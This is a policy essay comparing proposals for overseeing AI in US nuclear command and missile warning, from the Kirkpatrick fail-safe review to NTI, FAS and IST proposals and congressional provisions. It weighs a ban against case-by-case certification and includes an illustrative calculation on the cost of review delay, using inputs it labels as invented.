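Most published proposals for overseeing AI in nuclear command are much more modest than a new board with the power to keep software out of service. Some are for occasional reviews of the whole nuclear system, others for frameworks officials would use to judge AI, and others for rules on what AI may never do. They differ in who would conduct reviews and when, whether reviewers could block software, and what the public would learn.

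### The Kirkpatrick commission

A fail-safe review is a periodic, comprehensive review of a country's nuclear systems for the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The best-known American review took place in the early 1990s. Senator Sam Nunn urged the George H.W. Bush administration to hold it, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered a federal advisory committee led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations.

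Much of the committee's 1992 report is still secret. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes the released parts. Nunn co-chairs the initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns for new reviews, so it has an interest in making the first one look successful. But the initiative openly acknowledges in the summary how little anyone outside government knows.

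Three working groups and five study groups supported the committee, and one of the study groups assessed the command and control system. The groups heard from experts outside government, used red teams (people who play the adversary) and took account of dissenting views. These are good protections against groupthink, but they did not make the committee independent of Cheney, who had set it up and would decide what to do with its advice.

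The committee's mandate included the risk of war through misinterpretation or miscalculation, so it covered false warnings. However, the released recommendations on warning address sharing launch information with Russia and other countries, but not the reliability of American warning software.

Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, writes that the commission "authorized" more than 50 steps, which is too strong a word for an advisory committee. The department did act on at least one important recommendation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative found compelling evidence that the department finished adding coded locks to the weapons on ballistic missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. There is little public evidence about what happened to the committee's work on devices for destroying a missile launched by mistake, or to most of its advice on command and control.

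The locks show that an advisory review can lead to changes in even the most closely guarded weapons within about five years. But the committee examined the nuclear system only as it stood at the time, and nobody had to submit later versions to it. About 30 years passed before Congress ordered a similar review.

### The review in the fiscal 2022 defense act

In section 1644 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, Congress told the secretary of defense to provide for an independent review, similar to Kirkpatrick's, of the "safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear systems. The Biden administration said in its 2022 nuclear policy document that the review would include NC3 and the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review* lists nuclear use after a false warning among the dangers the review was meant to reduce.

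On paper, this review is the closest the United States has recently come to independently examining missile warning as a whole. The reviewers finished in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. Neither their names nor any version of their findings appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they looked at AI or whether any of them had worked on the systems under review.

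The initiative's fact sheet described the law as requiring a federal advisory committee, but the wording Andreasen quotes requires only a review conducted "in a manner similar to" the earlier one. An advisory committee normally must have a public charter and a public list of members, even if its meetings are closed, but a secretary can avoid both requirements by choosing another kind of panel.

The review's conclusions, like Kirkpatrick's, were advisory. Andreasen, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council in the 1990s, wrote shortly before the 2024 election that the next president would have to carry out the recommendations and make such reviews a regular practice. The Trump administration does not appear to have announced doing either.

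### Fail-safe reviews that cover AI

On 17 September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new generation of safety reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. In the initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams, a senior director there, argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that people make the important judgments, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. AI may undermine all three assumptions. She also points out that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

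Williams wants independent, comprehensive reviews at regular intervals that extend well beyond command and control to intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. This breadth is the best reason to hold such reviews even if Congress also creates a certifier. A certifier limited to missile warning software would not have reviewed the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026. A fail-safe review could examine how a similar false report might influence officers already trying to decide whether an attack was under way.

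The reviews would come too rarely to replace certification. FORGE is due for upgrades at least once a year, so a model that passed one review could be several versions out of date by the next. Williams also calls for reviews rather than approvals, so a program office could field each of those versions without waiting for sign-off.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative has held workshops on fail-safe reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. A government can conduct such a review without negotiating with anyone, but other countries have no way to check a review they took no part in. If China announced that it had examined its warning software and found it safe, the announcement would do little to reassure American officials.

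### A risk framework run by the department

The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes more continuous oversight. Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration and three parts of the Department of Defense would write a common method for judging AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and in warhead maintenance. The department's AI office and Strategic Command would then apply it.

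The memo's proposed method would be strictest where a failure could lead to escalation, as in early warning. Evaluators would measure how often a model produces confident falsehoods, using data from its intended setting. They would also attack the system and test it with operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure. This last idea is especially good, since a rested crew will probably catch more of a machine's mistakes than one at the end of a night shift.

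The memo's main weakness is its choice of evaluators. Strategic Command depends on missile warning and has argued for more AI. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The department's AI office has technical skill, but its job includes spreading the use of AI. Neither evaluator is independent, and the memo does not propose letting them stop a system or publish their findings.

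The memo would also give the AI office and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council or one of its subcommittees. The council brings together senior defense and energy officials to endorse military requirements and approve trade-offs. Its decisions matter, so adding people who understand AI would be useful. But the other members represent the organizations that buy, build and use the weapons, and they could easily overrule the new members.

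*On the Precipice*, the federation's January 2026 report, blames some of the trouble on the fact that too many organizations still share the work of modernizing NC3, even though Strategic Command leads the enterprise (Hays, 2026). A single strong manager would help the parts fit together but could also make independent certification harder, because whoever is responsible for delivering the whole system has the most to lose from a refusal to certify it.

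Hays also quotes General Cotton's 2025 pledge to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. Since warnings inform those decisions, the pledge seems to cover missile warning, which much of the law does not. But it sets no standard for how good the human check must be.

### Standards and agreements still in preparation

The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, has most explicitly identified certification as the gap. After a workshop in April 2025, it concluded that no existing framework credibly addresses how to certify and verify military AI, let alone AI in NC3. Its *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) announced an executive committee and four working groups on competition between countries, views from around the world, technical development, and norms and governance.

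The institute hopes to establish codes of conduct and standards for testing and evaluation. Standards would be valuable because a certifier could not simply borrow them from civil aviation. The working groups have also reached the right audience, since the institute's staff discussed emerging findings at Strategic Command's symposium that summer (Cortino, 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*). But a standard has no force until someone with authority adopts it. If Strategic Command adopted the standards, it would be judging its own systems by better criteria, which would be progress but not independent certification.

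Other proposals rely on agreements between countries. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn this broad principle into operational safeguards.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, spoke at that event. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he said the most consequential risks might come from AI speeding up decisions and shaping what commanders believe to be true, rather than from giving AI authority over weapons. He distinguished nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from NC3, the hardware and software that make it possible. The agreement between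 Biden and Xi protects nuclear command and control, so a president could comply with it fully while acting on a false warning from NC3.

With *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), Perry World House launched a project in November to find AI measures that Washington, Beijing and other nuclear powers might accept. The University of Pennsylvania center thinks AI may offer more room for cooperation than other nuclear issues, now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, has expired. Verification will be difficult because no government is likely to let a rival inspect its warning code. But two countries could agree that each will have its own body with the power to reject warning software and will publicly describe how that body works. Each country would still have to take the other's certificates partly on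 trust, but it could see who signed them and whether that person had the power to refuse.

### What Congress has required

Congress has so far written principles without setting conditions for fielding. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025 states a policy on AI and nuclear safeguards, but it does not require a program office to submit test results, obtain a signature or notify anyone before putting AI into a warning system.

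The fiscal 2026 act addressed AI assessment more generally. It required the department to form a team, led by its AI office, to develop a common framework for assessing the models it uses. Applying the framework to missile warning could improve the evidence there, but the people applying it would still answer to the secretary of defense, as the buyers and users do.

A 2023 bill sponsored by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, among others, would have set a firmer limit. It would have denied federal money for any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon, or chose targets for such a launch, without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. The bill would probably still have allowed a network that only showed crews whether a track was a missile.

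The defense bills for fiscal 2027, or a later act, would create a certifier of warning software only if they named an authority outside the chain that buys and uses the software and forbade ordinary use without that authority's approval. A provision that only requires human control, a report or a framework would not change who decides whether the software can be used.

None of the proposals in the table passes that test.

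| Proposal | Who would review | When | Power to stop fielding | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkpatrick commission | An advisory committee chartered by the secretary of defense | Once, on existing systems and possible improvements | No | A heavily redacted report |
| Review under the fiscal 2022 act | Reviewers whose names are not public | Once, ending in 2024 | No | Almost nothing; Congress received a briefing |
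| AI-informed reviews, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative | Independent reviewers in each country | Periodically | None proposed | Up to each government |
| Risk framework, from the Federation of American Scientists | The department's AI office and Strategic Command | When officials consider adding AI | None proposed | No publication proposed |
| Standards, from the Institute for Security and Technology | Whoever adopts them | Not settled | None on their own | Probably the standards, but not test results |
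| Agreements between nuclear powers | Each country, unless the parties agree on inspection | Not settled | Depends on the agreement | Probably the text of the commitments |
| Fiscal 2025 policy statement | Nobody named | No set point | No | The statement itself |
| 2023 launch bill | Nobody named | Before spending money on a banned system | Yes, but only for launch and targeting | The ban itself |

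### Whether to ban AI or certify it

Some critics would ban AI from parts of nuclear command rather than approve it case by case. Shanahan, though generally a strong supporter of military AI, said in 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. There is now wide agreement that a machine should not decide to launch, but not on how much further a ban should reach, and especially whether it should cover learned models in missile warning.

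Supporters of a broad ban can argue that testing has limits, so a certificate would have to rest partly on the certifier's judgment. The certificate might also do harm by giving crews an official reason to trust a score that nobody fully understood. A ban would also be less vulnerable to regulatory capture than case-by-case approval, and easier to explain to other governments.

Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball warns that the speed AI makes possible could weaken human oversight of the plans behind nuclear decisions as well as the decisions themselves. A certifier that looked at one program at a time could miss this, because programs that are each accurate could together lead commanders to believe they had to decide faster. Kimball's warning is about "unconstrained" AI, however, so it supports strict limits as much as a complete ban.

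The best objection to a broad ban is that it would also need an inspector. Since the warning system already contains AI, someone would have to decide which programs were illegal, inspect them, and check that later upgrades did not reintroduce a banned model. If the program office did this itself, enforcement would depend on how accurately it described its own software. An outside inspector with access to the code and the power to refuse approval would effectively be an independent certifier.

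Supporters of a ban could fairly answer that this inspector's job would be much easier, because an engineer can usually find out whether a program contains a neural network much faster than they can show that the network is reliable. A ban might therefore need only a small office, a serious advantage when so few people understand both AI and missile sensors.

A complete ban on learned models would also exclude low-risk uses, such as adding a label that crews could ignore to a track that stays on the screen. It makes more sense for Congress to ban particular uses. It could forbid learned models to remove tracks from the crew's main screen, to combine the infrared and radar data on which the cross-check depends, or to change themselves in service. A certifier would enforce those bans and judge all other uses on the evidence. EASA has a somewhat similar plan to keep machine learning out of the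 most critical aircraft functions at first. Congress could later lift a ban if the evidence improved, but a program office could not lift it alone.

### Whether review would delay a safer system

Other critics worry that strict review would keep out software that makes false alarms less likely. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. Agahi thinks AI could improve how the warning system processes, verifies and presents information. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, AI could also handle large amounts of satellite and radar data, giving leaders more time to decide.

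The existing system can also fail. Its warning computers did in 1979 and 1980, and they used no neural networks. A certifier that demanded near-perfect evidence from every replacement could leave crews with something worse for years. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, says AI already advances faster than the department can buy it. Another approval would widen that gap, especially if the review took as long as Limerick's, which lasted more than three years, a very long time in machine learning.

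Supporters of review can reply that nobody has shown publicly that AI would reduce false alarms of an attack. Northrop Grumman's filter mostly removes false tracks that crews already discard. It may still fail on the rare false track that is convincing enough to alarm everyone. If the developer has evidence that the software reduces serious false alarms, a certifier would ask for that same evidence, so collecting it should not be extra work.

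If the existing system would falsely report an attack once in 30 years and a good network would halve that rate, delaying the network by a year would add about 0.017 expected false reports (1/30 − 1/60).

Suppose that a flawed network would cause one false report every three years, that it would stay in service for three years, and that review would catch half of all flawed networks. If p is the chance that a network is flawed, review prevents an average of 0.5 × p × 3 × (1/3 − 1/30), or 0.45p, false reports. On these figures, a one-year review is worthwhile if more than about 4 percent of networks are flawed, and a three-year review is worthwhile if more than about 11 percent are.

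The inputs are invented, but they make both sides' arguments easier to judge. Supporters of rapid adoption are right that a slow review needs much more justification than a quick one, so a certifier should have enough staff to work quickly. But to justify skipping review, they would need to be very confident in their software, and developers of new systems seldom have good grounds for that much confidence. The calculation leaves out missed launches. Including them would strengthen the case for review, because peacetime operation is much less likely to reveal a network's blind spots than its false alarms.
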